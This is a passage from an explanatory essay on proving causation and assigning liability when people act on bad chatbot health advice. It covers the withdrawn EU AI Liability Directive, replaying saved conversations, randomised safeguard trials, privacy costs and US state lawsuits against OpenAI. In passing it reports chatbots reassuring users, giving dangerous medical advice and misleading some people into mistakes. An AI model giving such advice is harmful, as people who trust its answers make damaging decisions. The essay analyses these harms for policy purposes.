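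The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have done little for people who follow bad AI advice, because its preamble excluded cases in which an AI only advises and a human then acts. The Commission's reasoning was that causation is no harder to establish in these cases than in cases without AI. That is true of the link between the person's act and the harm, but it is harder to show that the advice led to the act.

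### Records that would make causation easier to judge

The most valuable record would be of what the user already intended to do when they asked the chatbot for advice. Earlier messages, phone calls, searches and appointments can provide clues, and they are more reliable than what someone remembers once a lawsuit has begun. A company could also ask a small random sample of consenting users what they plan to do before the chatbot answers. Since being asked might change their decisions, the company would need to compare these users with others it didn't ask.

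A court also needs the exact advice and a complete record of the system that produced it, including the model version, hidden instructions, saved memories and any web pages the chatbot had read. The model's name alone is not enough. Winters used GPT-4o throughout, but OpenAI updated it in January and March 2025, and in April it let ChatGPT use earlier conversations. ChatGPT had also saved a note that Winters believed in trusting God more than himself, which may have shaped its later replies.

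With a record of the conversation and a saved copy of the model, an expert could replay the conversation. Suppose the original system reassures the user in 900 of 1,000 replays, but in only 50 of 1,000 when a proposed safeguard is added. This is strong evidence that the safeguard would have changed the advice, but it doesn't show whether the user would have acted on the better advice. Replays also become less useful after the first changed reply, because nobody knows what the user would have written next.

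Randomised comparison groups can provide some of the missing evidence. Companies often release changes gradually, so they could choose at random who gets a new safeguard first, then ask consenting users in both groups what they did. Comparing the answers would give courts the estimate they need of the safeguard's effect on decisions. That estimate would be more convincing if the company had collected the data before anyone sued.

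### The costs of keeping records and running trials

Logs of health questions are very private, and linking them to medical records makes a leak more damaging. Lawsuits can also affect the privacy of people who aren't involved in them. In 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping detailed records only for a limited time, or by letting users save a sealed copy. But a user who discovers an injury late may find the evidence gone.

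Companies also have a reason not to study the harm they cause, because claimants can use the results against them. A company that finds a problem and publishes it may look worse in court than one that never checked. The EU's disclosure rule doesn't oblige a company to run an experiment, so it helps only if the evidence already exists. Regulators could require some studies, or give independent researchers access, so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage.

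People in a trial's comparison group may miss out on a safeguard that would have helped them. This matters less when the company can't release the safeguard to everyone at once, because some people would have to wait anyway. If early results show a clear benefit, the company should stop the trial and give everyone the safeguard, even though the estimate of its effect will be less precise.

Liability can also deprive people of help. The chatbot that misled 56 people and saved 96 from mistakes reduced the total number of mistakes by 40. If the company that made it had to pay for the 56 and got no credit for the 96, it might withdraw the chatbot. Claims based on a missing safeguard give the company a better incentive, because it can avoid them by improving the advice.

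### One case and many small harms

Courts deciding compensation need different evidence from regulators. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of a serious mistake from 10 to 11 in every 10,000 users, and never prevents one. If 10 million people use it, it causes 1,000 extra mistakes. But there is only a 9% chance that it misled any given one of the 11,000 people who make the mistake. Without further evidence about their own cases, all of them would lose in court.

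A regulator doesn't need to identify the 1,000. If it knows the average effect, it can order a change or set a penalty that reflects the total harm. It should also count mistakes that the chatbot prevents, as long as it checks whether the benefits and harms fall on different groups. A good average effect doesn't excuse a careless reply to one person, who may still have a strong claim if the evidence in her own case is good.

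American states have begun to sue on behalf of the public. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI under its law against unfair or deceptive practices, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight more states announced suits on 14 October. States can generally seek penalties for deceptive marketing without proving that it changed a particular user's decision. A state can therefore win without showing how much harm the advice caused, so a win would not settle that question.

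Researchers would need about 1.6 million people in each group of a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 11 mistakes per 10,000. Few organisations apart from the chatbot companies could run a trial that large, so a regulator would need the power to order one and inspect the results.
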